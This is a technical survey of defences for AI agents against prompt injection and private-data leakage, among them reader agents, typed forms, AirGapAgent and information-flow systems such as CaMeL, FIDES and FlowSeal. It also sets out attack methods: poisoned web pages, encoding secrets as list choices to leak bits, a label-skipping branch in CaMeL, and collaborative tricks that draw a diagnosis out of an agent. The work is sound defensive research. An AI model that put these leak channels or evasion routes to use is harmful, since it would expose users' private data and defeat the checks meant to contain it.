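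Brewer and Nash also foresaw two ways around the wall. The first is to use two programs, each opening one competitor's file, so they applied the rule to the person and not to each program he runs. A user leaves the same gap if she treats two sessions as separate while they share her accounts and folders. The second way is through a third file. One analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into a bank's file, and a colleague who advises Oil Company B reads them there. Two agents that share a notes folder can leak information in the same way. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash bar anyone who can read one company's undisguised data from writing to another company's file.

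They let disguised data go anywhere because they assume nobody can work out whose it is. They set aside the problem of inference, and the Lee's Market searches show how much can go wrong under that assumption.

Low-water-mark rules protect the work itself. Each program and each file has an integrity level, which expresses how far the system trusts it. A program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level:

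new level of the program = min(its old level, level of the file)

LOMAC, a security add-on for Linux, treats every network connection as a low-level file. *Monitoring Processes*, part of its documentation, explains that LOMAC demotes a program as soon as the program first reads from the network, and that every program it starts afterwards begins at the low level. A demoted program may change only files at its new level or below. Because reading from the network triggers the demotion, nobody has to list the dangerous programs in advance.

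Under such a rule, an agent that had read a rates page could still read the woman's mortgage folder, with egress closed, but it couldn't change anything there. It would save its drafts in a separate folder.

The drawback is what researchers at Stony Brook University call self-revocation, in which a program reads something, loses privileges it was relying on, and fails in a way its developers never prepared for. An agent might work on a spreadsheet for an hour, check one rate on the web, and then be unable to save the spreadsheet. It would have to start a new session to regain its old level.

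*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that applies rules of this kind to agents. It keeps a history of each session and refuses forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time, because an agent that asked for a private file and a web page at the same moment might otherwise get both.

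### Why a summary is not a cleaned text

A reader agent keeps the web page itself out of the main agent's context. The main agent sends the reader to a page. The reader has no private data and no tools beyond what it needs to read, so an injection on the page can't make it do much. It writes a summary, and only the summary goes back. (Willison's dual-model pattern is stricter and hides even the reader's output from the main agent.)

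The reader writes the summary after reading any malicious instructions on the page, so summarizing may not remove the threat. An attacker who controls the reader can dictate the summary and use it to send the main agent any text he likes.

The attacker may not even need to control the reader. A reader that summarized the poisoned rates page honestly would repeat his request for the current offer, including the address, because the request looks like the most useful information on the page.

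*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires a reader agent's output to meet fixed constraints, such as being a number, before an agent with tools may see it. One of the paper's examples is a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, looks them up in a database or asks a doctor, and then rewords the answer. An injection in the patient's message can survive in the summary, so deleting the message before the last step isn't enough if the summary stays. A doctor who read the summary would probably notice an obvious attack, but might miss one written in invisible characters. The paper proposes recording the symptoms in a structured form with no free-text answers.

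The software company ConductorOne uses readers in a product whose agents approve or deny employees' requests for access to systems. According to ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, the readers have no approval tool and usually turn a request into a choice from a list. Sometimes they pass on a summary, which ConductorOne describes as "a cleaned reduction, not the original phrasing". But if an attacker writes that an outage is under way and that policy waives review during outages, the deciding agent will still read much the same claims in the summary. ConductorOne gives no test results for this part of the design.

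A summary does little harm in private mode, where the agent cannot send data out, but it is a poor safeguard for an agent that can.

### A form that accepts only listed values

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the summary with a form. The reader may fill it in only with whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote beforehand. None of these can hold a sentence, so they can't carry an instruction. Most model providers offer a setting that forces output into such a format.

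They built three pairs of agents, one with the form and one without, and attacked both.

| Task | Success without form | Success with form | Attacks succeeding without form | Attacks succeeding with form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings by email | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The reader scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is, and the shopping agent receives only the median of each score. For meetings, the reader picks from a list of time slots. Neither task is done worse, because the agent needs only the scores or the slot from the text.

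The form for a bug report names one of about fifty types of bug and lists suspicious places in the code by file and line number. It leaves out the user's own explanation of what went wrong, which reduces the number of successful repairs by about a third. The form also took a lot of work to design, and Jacob and colleagues tested it on a separate set of bugs before settling on a version.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still mislead the main agent by putting false values in a form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a reason not to worry too much. In their example, an agent emails all of this month's invoices to the accounts department. If a reader may answer only yes or no to whether a file is an invoice, a malicious file can at most cause itself to be sent along with the invoices, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice.

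For the mortgage job, the internet agent could fill in one row per lender: the lender's name from a list of 16, the rate, the length of the fixed period, and whether there is a fee. A false rate might waste the woman's afternoon, but it couldn't contain instructions for her agent.

### Counting the bits

A form also limits how much data can leave. Suppose an injected email has taken over the agent in private mode, and the agent may send the internet agent only a lender's name from the list of 16. It can still leak data through a code agreed with the attacker, in which the first lender stands for 0000, the second for 0001, and so on. A field with *n* allowed values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is 4 bits for 16 lenders, so leaking a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 128 / 4 = 32 crossings.

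Free text can carry far more information. Each of the 95 printable ASCII characters carries up to log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits, so a 200-character message can carry about 1,300 bits, enough for ten such keys.

| What may cross | Most it can carry | Crossings needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 128 |
| One of 16 lenders | 4 bits | 32 |
| A rate from 0.00% to 15.00%, in steps of 0.01 | 10.6 bits | 13 |
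| 30 free characters | 197 bits | 1 |
| 200 free characters | 1,314 bits | 1 |

If the gate lets through one lender's name a day, stealing the key takes a month, so changing the key every week prevents the theft. This doesn't protect small secrets, which take only a few crossings to leak. A loan of up to a million pounds, rounded to the nearest thousand, is one of about a thousand possible amounts, which is about 10 bits, or three crossings. Leaking whether a bank has ever turned the woman down takes one crossing. The timing of the messages can carry a little more information, which the table ignores.

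The permitted types alone don't guarantee a low capacity. A standard decimal number occupies 64 bits, so two of them could hold the key. Jacob and colleagues chose their types to keep instructions from coming in, and they cap the length of lists so that nobody can spell out text in numbers. To stop secrets from getting out, a designer also has to limit the range of every field and the number of forms.

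### Choosing the data before anyone asks

Sometimes a task can't succeed unless private facts leave. A restaurant needs a name and a phone number for a booking. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, propose to select those facts before the outside party has had a chance to speak:

1. The user describes the task.
2. A minimiser, a language model with access to her whole profile, picks out the facts that the task requires.
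3. A second model talks to the outside party and has only those facts.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the user decides whether to release it.

The outsider's words never reach the minimiser, so he can't use them to get it to release more. In one attack, he says that aliens have invaded and that the assistant must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. An ordinary assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra, with the user's full profile in its context, withheld 94% of the facts it should have withheld when the questions were plain, but only 45% under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases. However, it supplied only 89% of the facts the task required, compared with 99% for the ordinary assistant.

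These results come from the easier part of the test. On the full set of 26 kinds of fact and eight tasks, the figures during an attack were 33% and 93%. The models are now more than two years old, and the profiles were synthetic. Gemini Ultra also labelled which facts were appropriate to share, and its labels treated holiday preferences as a reasonable thing for an employer to ask about in a job interview.

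The minimiser depends heavily on a precise request. A vague one, such as "Sort out my mortgage", would give it almost no basis for withholding anything. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area of the task, such as health care, the share of private facts it protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack.

The design also assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy. That holds for a list of facts about her, but not for a real folder, where an email containing injected instructions could influence what the minimiser selects. A partition that uses a minimiser would therefore still need a narrow form or some other check to limit what the minimiser passes out.

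Later work puts the check inside the agent. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes a model list each piece of information it is about to share, along with the sender, recipient and terms, and judge whether sharing it is appropriate. On a standard set of tasks, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. When OpenAI's o3 used live tools such as email, leaks fell from 24.3% to 6.7% in jobs with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in jobs with three. In the o3 tests, the check was part of the agent's own instructions, so the model judging what to share also read the incoming messages, which AirGapAgent was built to avoid.

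### A person at the gate

Duffield's return to research, AirGapAgent's fourth step and the woman's copying of files all rely on a person to stop a bad transfer. Anthropic tested how well people do something similar and published the experiment in August 2026 with its other tests of auto mode.

It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 943.

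Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the result to justify changing that product. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a disk had been ruined. The study also covered commands rather than releases of data, and someone who can't judge a shell command may still recognise her own salary in an outgoing message. She won't recognise it if it is encoded, and nobody could spot a stolen key encoded as a series of lenders' names.

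People seem to pay more attention to approval requests that are rare and in plain language. In Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. They may reject many of those plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them. Plans are infrequent and plainly worded, and hand-offs can be too if their designer keeps them small. In the mortgage job, the woman would approve a request of a dozen words and a table of 16 rates.

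## How information-flow control works inside one agent

A partition treats everything an agent has read the same way. Once the agent in private mode has opened the mortgage offer, its firewall blocks it from sending out a question about bank holidays as well as the offer itself, which is why hand-offs need so much planning. Information-flow control (IFC) keeps a single agent, and software around the model labels each piece of data by secrecy and trustworthiness. The software checks these labels before the agent sends the data or acts on it.

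### Labels and two checks

Dorothy Denning set out the general model in 1976. Each value has a security class, and information may flow from one class to another only if an agreed order between the classes allows it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the two kinds of class that matter for agents to two other early models. Bell and LaPadula's model protects confidentiality, which means that secret information must not reach anyone who has no right to read it. Biba's protects integrity by preventing low-trust information from influencing an action that requires high trust. LOMAC enforces a rule like Biba's: it lowers a program's trust level once the program has read from the network.

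A group at Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gave the data in an agent both kinds of label. The integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label is the set of people and services that may read the value. Such labels form a lattice, which means that some are stricter than others and that any two have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Anything made from two values takes the join of their labels:

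(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The first part is T only if both values are trusted. The second part includes only people allowed to read both values, since someone allowed to read just one shouldn't see a text based on both.

In the mortgage job, suppose the woman trusts the file she downloaded from her lender and is happy for her broker to see it. She doesn't trust the text of the broker's emails, because he forwards things other people wrote.

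| Value | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Her request, with the broker's address | T | Everyone |
| The mortgage offer | T | She, her lender, the broker |
| The broker's earlier emails | U | She, the broker |
| A page of published rates | U | Everyone |
| The attacker's paragraph and address | U | Everyone |
| A comparison of the offer with the rates | U | She, her lender, the broker |
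| A letter based on all of these | U | She, the broker |

Each time the model writes a tool call, the software looks at the labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, use two checks:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to make the call, and every argument that matters, must have the label T.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers, so recipients ⊆ R.

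A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, must pass the first check. A call that only sends data needs to pass only one of the two checks. If no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send, the software treats the call as one the user wanted.

The attacker's email fails both checks because the model decided to send it after reading an untrusted page, and the attacker is not a permitted reader of the offer. The letter to the broker passes the second check, so one agent can do the whole job, including sending the letter. Costa and colleagues point out that the permitted-flow check doesn't prevent injection and only limits where an injected agent can send data.

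### Label creep

Labeling a model's output is harder than labeling the files it reads, because the model processes its whole context as one sequence and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced which words. The safe approach is to give the context the join of the labels on everything in it, and to give all the model's output that same label. A single untrusted page then makes everything the model writes afterward untrusted, including sentences unrelated to the page. This effect is called label creep, and the label can only get stricter until the session ends.

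If the agent opens the mortgage offer first, it may still load one page of rates, because nothing untrusted has influenced it yet. The request for a second page fails both checks: the context is now untrusted, and the second lender has no right to read the offer. If the agent loads all the pages first and then opens the offer, every step passes, but it can't use the web afterwards. The labels produce the same one-way switch that Duffield built by hand, with the same drawback for jobs where a private file determines what to look up.

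Some researchers try to make the label less restrictive. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then has the model write the answer again using only those messages. Most work, however, has focused on keeping the untrusted text out of the main model's context.

### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes information between them. It stores text in named variables and shows the privileged model only the names.

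For the mortgage job, the privileged model has the controller open the offer and store it in $VAR1, then fetch the rates pages and store them in $VAR2. The privileged model receives only the variable names. It then has the controller run the quarantined model to compare $VAR1 with $VAR2 and draft a letter, store the result in $VAR3, and email it to the broker. The attacker's paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The controller passes the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when it can verify that output, for example when the output must be one of a fixed set of categories.

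Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user can also still be tricked. A quarantined model that has been prompt-injected could encode her data as a meaningless-looking string and tell her to paste it into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey.

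An attacker can also control the values that the plan uses. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the comparison to the address in the broker's latest email. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model reads the address from an email that an attacker wrote. The assistant takes only the actions she asked for, but the offer still goes to the wrong person.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

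Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 to close that gap. It keeps the two models and adds labels to the values. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. For the mortgage job the program might look like this:

```
offer  = read_file("offer.pdf")
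pages  = [load_page(a) for a in lender_addresses]
letter = quarantined_model("Compare these and draft a letter", offer, pages)
send_email(to=broker, body=letter)
```

CaMeL runs the program line by line in its own interpreter. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on an extension of CaMeL, describes this policy as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. The letter's capabilities record that the letter draws on the offer, so the interpreter would refuse to email it to a stranger.

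The attacker's paragraph cannot add a fifth line to the program, because the planner finished writing it before the page loaded. Label creep is also much milder. The second line runs after the agent has opened the offer, but the lenders' addresses come from the woman's request, not the offer, so the interpreter can let all the pages load.

The drawback is that the planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so developers must document the exact format of every tool's output in advance. The planner can include branches ("if the page lists a fee, do this"), and untrusted data may determine which branch the program takes, but the planner can't add a new step in response to that data.

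Branches in a planner's code can let untrusted data determine which tools an agent uses. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a banking task in which the user asks it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the tools. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policy checks were switched off.

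### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, plans step by step like an ordinary agent and hides less from the planner. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each part's label with the context's label. It shows the planner the parts that wouldn't make the context's label stricter and puts the rest in variables. The planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its text.

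The planner can learn about a variable's contents in two ways. It can inspect the variable, in which case the context takes on the variable's label, or it can query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner requests a yes or no and inspects only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without inspecting it.

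FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, in the order

yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. The reasoning is the same as for typed hand-offs between two agents.

### The results of 2025

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the chat service Slack. The emails, files and pages the agent reads contain injected instructions. Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o in 2025. The basic agent in the table has labels but no hidden variables. The last column counts successful attacks, excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged.

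| Agent and policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Label creep causes most of the loss in the second row. On Slack, the basic agent completed 93.3% of the tasks without the checks and 20.0% with them. Hiding data in variables recovers a good part of the loss, though in banking FIDES still completes only about half as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Many of those failures are correct under the policy, because the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

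The counts of zero successful attacks depend on the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company would have to guess which fields attackers would use.

A better model loses less. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

CaMeL's 2025 results were similar. Garby and colleagues report that its original evaluation counted two injections as successful. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said to pay. The other was a false alarm, in which the agent quoted a hotel review and the benchmark's text matching mistook the quote for a successful attack. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in 2026, it completed 37.5% of them with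 its policies on. With the policies off, it completed 66.7% using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5, another recent model.

### Planning around a blocked step

When a check fails, the agent can stop or ask the user. A careful agent without labels asks before every consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues argue that the questions labels make unnecessary should count as a benefit of using them.

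Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner can see each tool's policy, which is stated in the tool's description, and the label of its own context. Before revealing a variable, the planner has to justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted. If a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten approvals.

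With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking for any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1%, the basic agent with labels 35.5%, and an agent without labels, which has to ask about every consequential action, 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia and FIDES completed nearly the same number of tasks, but Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across its completed tasks and FIDES about 37. *APPA* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which the software looks for a permitted way to continue after a blocked call, so the planner doesn't have to choose between endorsement and approval.

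The security result assumes that the user rejects every malicious call she is asked to approve. That is hard to believe, given that Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because a user who wrongly trusts one email has approved everything that follows from it.

### Other agents, later days and web pages

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it, and they can be lost when one system passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every agent follows its own rules. They used three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The first agent read the applicant database, which contained an instruction left by an attacker, and the second put the summary into a message asking for it to be sent to Julie. The third agent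 received that message as its user's request, so its planner treated the attacker's words as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. One holds an instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering it. The other holds data, which keeps its labels and is never passed to the receiving planner. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

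The first figure is an average over five models, driven mostly by two older ones, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. AgentDojo's stock attacks have become too weak to show what labels add to a recent model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero is weak evidence of how it would fare against attackers who adapt. The loss of completed work is also shrinking. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point for those two.

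Saved notes can lose their labels too. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number and pays it the next day. Their system, SPA, stores each saved result with its label. A later planner sees a description of the result, such as "invoice from Acme", but not its contents. The planner writes one complete plan for each request, and SPA checks the whole plan before any tool runs. SPA rejects an unsafe plan without letting the planner revise it, because repeated revisions might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check.

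In August 2026 they reported that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against SPA, and that 0.2% succeeded on a version whose tasks span several requests. Turning on the labels cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and on the longer version from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the rejected plans used something the agent had read to decide on an action, as much legitimate office work does.

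A browser presents another difficulty because one web page can contain a shop's prices, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card number. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a website's operators mark each element of a page with its trust level and who may read it. The user lists the sites whose marks she accepts, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. It replaces an element with a variable if showing the element would make the context's label stricter. The agent can click on a listed site only if its context is trusted, because the user may be logged in there and a click could place an order.

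Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 mock websites against a worst-case attacker, who controls the model's output once it has read anything untrusted. No attack succeeded with any of the five models tested, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks. They needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, from a simulated user who never made a mistake. Under the same attacker, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when data moves from one website to another.

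This works only if website owners mark the elements on their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this marking to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But SPIDES treats an unmarked element on a listed site as trusted and public, so if a shop forgets to mark its reviews, SPIDES will trust whatever customers write in them.

### What the proofs leave out

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. An agent that satisfies it never copies secret data to where unauthorised people can read it, but may still reveal a secret through its actions. If the agent loads one lender's page for loans above £500,000 and another's for smaller ones, each lender can infer something about the loan's size from a visit. A stricter property, noninterference, requires that secret inputs not affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues reject it because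 it would forbid nearly every outward action once the agent had read a secret.

Garby and colleagues take up the stricter property. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They proved, with the proof checker Lean, that all programs in the language have a form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes and runs on the spot. The form permits one leak by design: a secret may influence whether a program finishes. A model's output is partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. If μ and ν are the distributions of what an outsider sees under two different secrets, and the program fails to finish with probability *d*(μ) and *d*(ν), then

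½ Σ |μ − ν| ≤ (*d*(μ) + *d*(ν)) / 2

If it fails to finish 2% of the time under one secret and 4% under the other, the two distributions differ by at most 3%. If it always finishes, the outsider learns nothing.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL leaks more than this. Its interpreter makes a variable's label stricter only in a branch that the program actually takes, and the secret can lie in the branch it skips:

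```
small = True
large = True
if loan > 500000: small = False
if small: large = False
if large: send_email(stranger, "large loan")
```

When the loan is large, the program skips the fourth line. The variable `large` keeps its initial public label even though its value now reveals the size of the loan, and the email goes out. An attacker would first have to get such code into the plan, which CaMeL's planner is meant to prevent. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop that restarts the program is outside the label tracking. Each attempt can therefore reveal one more bit. SPA plans only once, so it has no such loop.

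Their own agent, Randori, tests its program on made-up data until it works and only then runs it on the real accounts. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with all its checks on, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill in a text file that the attacker had rewritten, and labels don't show whether a bill is genuine.

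Randori could be fooled this way because its programs may endorse data. Without endorsement, both attacks would have failed, but when Garby and colleagues removed it, completion dropped from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. The theorem still guarantees that endorsement can't leak secrets. But it doesn't establish which data deserve endorsement, and nothing stops a planner from endorsing everything.

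### Declassification, where judgement returns

Just as endorsement relaxes the trust label, declassification relaxes the secrecy label, releasing data that could not otherwise be shared under its label. The woman's agent can write to her broker without declassifying anything only because she had already put him on the list of readers. If a new lender asks for proof of income and the payslip's label lists only her, someone has to decide whether that lender may see it for that purpose.

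The either-or rule for sending data makes that decision automatically when nothing untrusted has influenced the call, by letting the secret data out. Researchers call this robust declassification. The rule protects her from strangers but not from the model's own mistakes. For example, if she asks the agent to look into a new lender and it hasn't yet read anything untrusted, the rule would let it send the payslip whether or not the lender needs it.

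Kolluri and colleagues considered letting Prudentia ask for declassification as it asks for endorsement, but preferred to have the user approve each call because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Restricting a source to short answers doesn't ensure that a release is appropriate either. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that can answer only yes or no when asked whether a confidential draft is approved for release. One bit is too little to carry an injection, but a yes is enough to release the draft, so the software also has to check that the source had the right to approve it.

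The obvious way to spare the user these questions is to let the agent's model answer them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when the same model reads an adversary's requests and decides what to disclose. In the paper's running example, Jane's agent holds the diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his former wife, Emily, wants it. When the agent receives a request for information, its detailed instructions require it to verify who is asking, ask Mark for consent and wait for his answer.

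Emily gets around the orders without asking for the information directly. In one method, she opens a shared page for working notes with a blank section for Jane, and the agent fills in Mark's health information. In another, she shares a page that mixes true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to tidy it. The agent deletes the false statements, leaving only the true ones. In the third, she asks through one channel and collects the answer through another, so the agent doesn't connect the two. None of these methods is prompt injection, because each message is ordinary collaboration. They extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items, while the attacks that other researchers had designed those orders to stop extracted at most 3.0%.

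Shim and colleagues then moved the check out of the model. Their system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and origin, and a program between the agent and its tools checks these labels before anything is written or shared. The agent can't skip the check by misunderstanding what it is doing. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack, and the agent completed 72.4% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Another defence, PrivacyChecker, has the model itself judge each disclosure. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying trick extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent with PrivacyChecker and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

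Even FlowSeal needs a language model for one check, which is whether a proposed text reveals a protected record in different words. That model receives the records and the text but not the conversation, so Emily can't argue with it, though she may have influenced the text. Shim and colleagues also left prompt injection out of their tests, arguing that recent models resist it well and that other tools can handle it. Their example of such a model is GPT-5.6 Sol, but attackers succeeded against it in Anthropic's July tests.

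## Partition and information-flow control compared

A strict partition is a simple case of information-flow control. It has two labels, applies them to whole deployments instead of individual pieces of data, and allows no declassification. Most of the differences between a partition and a labelled agent follow from these three restrictions.

### Two labels and no exceptions

Call the labels public and private, and let information flow from public to private but not back. Each deployment gets one label before it starts. Internet mode is public, like the internet itself, and private mode is private. Data may pass from deployment *a* to deployment *b* only if

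label(*a*) ⊑ label(*b*)

This lets a file of mortgage rates into private mode but lets nothing out. The divided mortgage job is slightly less strict, because the woman manually declassifies the finished letter by sending it herself.

A partition treats everything in private mode as private, so it doesn't depend on labels that correctly track which sentence came from which file. It may treat a text as more secret than it is, but never as less. Even if the model rewords the offer, encodes it or mixes it with a recipe, the firewall still blocks the result. The partition therefore also blocks every job in which private data has to shape something that goes out, including the harmless ones.

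The two labels protect only secrecy. If the woman also applied Biba's integrity rule, with private mode as the trusted side, she couldn't transfer anything into private mode, not even the rates. The secrecy rule already blocks transfers out, so the two modes couldn't exchange any data. A workable partition therefore treats private mode as untrusted.

Operating systems that track information flow usually label a whole process, while programming languages label each variable. The coarser method need not block more, though researchers believed for decades that it must. Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022) proved this in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* by translating programs of each kind into programs of the other that behave the same. Rajani and Garg (2018), in *Types for Information Flow Control*, had already shown it for systems that check labels before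 a program runs. Both results require the coarse system to be able to confine a sensitive step, so that the rest of the program doesn't take on its label.

A partition with enough compartments might therefore be as permissive as fine-grained IFC. But the translation works on a program whose explicit steps show where to divide it, and a model's reasoning over one long context has no such dividing points.

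Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much extra compartments help when there are two labels and no declassification. Each task had 20 tool calls, and an agent that touched sensitive data stayed sensitive from then on. They measured the loss as the share of calls that brought in sensitive data or ran under the sensitive label. The loss fell as the number of agents rose from five to 20, and it was lower still when a few dedicated agents held all the sensitive tools. It never reached zero, because calls that bring in sensitive data always count. With ten such calls out of 20, the loss is at least half in any arrangement. If every agent can talk to every other, going from five agents to 20 also raises the number of connections to monitor from 10 to 190.

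The simulation did not use a language model, and it counted calls as lost even when a real policy would have allowed them. It still supports the basic idea of a partition, which is to give the sensitive tools their own agent.

### What each one guarantees

A partition guarantees that nothing in private mode reaches the internet, even if the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. It does not restrict what the agent does to the files inside. Information-flow labels can also restrict actions, for example by preventing an untrusted email from triggering a payment.

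*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) offers a precise way to compare such guarantees. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A defence passes if an attacker can get no more information or actions from the real agent than from the imaginary one. A proof checker verified the results for simplified models of agents.

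The closest thing to a partition in Dongol's catalogue is a fence. By the time the agent first reads something untrusted, the fence has removed every tool an injection could call. This stopped all the modelled attacks on agents, but it also stopped an agent from paying a legitimate bill and left a support desk unable to answer anyone. A list of approved payees allowed the agent to pay the bill and blocked payments to anyone not on the list, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

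Two other narrow defences each stopped one harm and missed the other. An agent that could fetch only one approved address leaked nothing, but an attacker could make it fetch that address when nobody had asked. An agent with a quarantined model and no labels took no unwanted actions, but the model could put the user's notes into an answer the agent was already going to send. A restriction that took effect after the first untrusted email stopped neither harm. A partition can't take effect too late in this way, because the user sets up the modes before the session begins.

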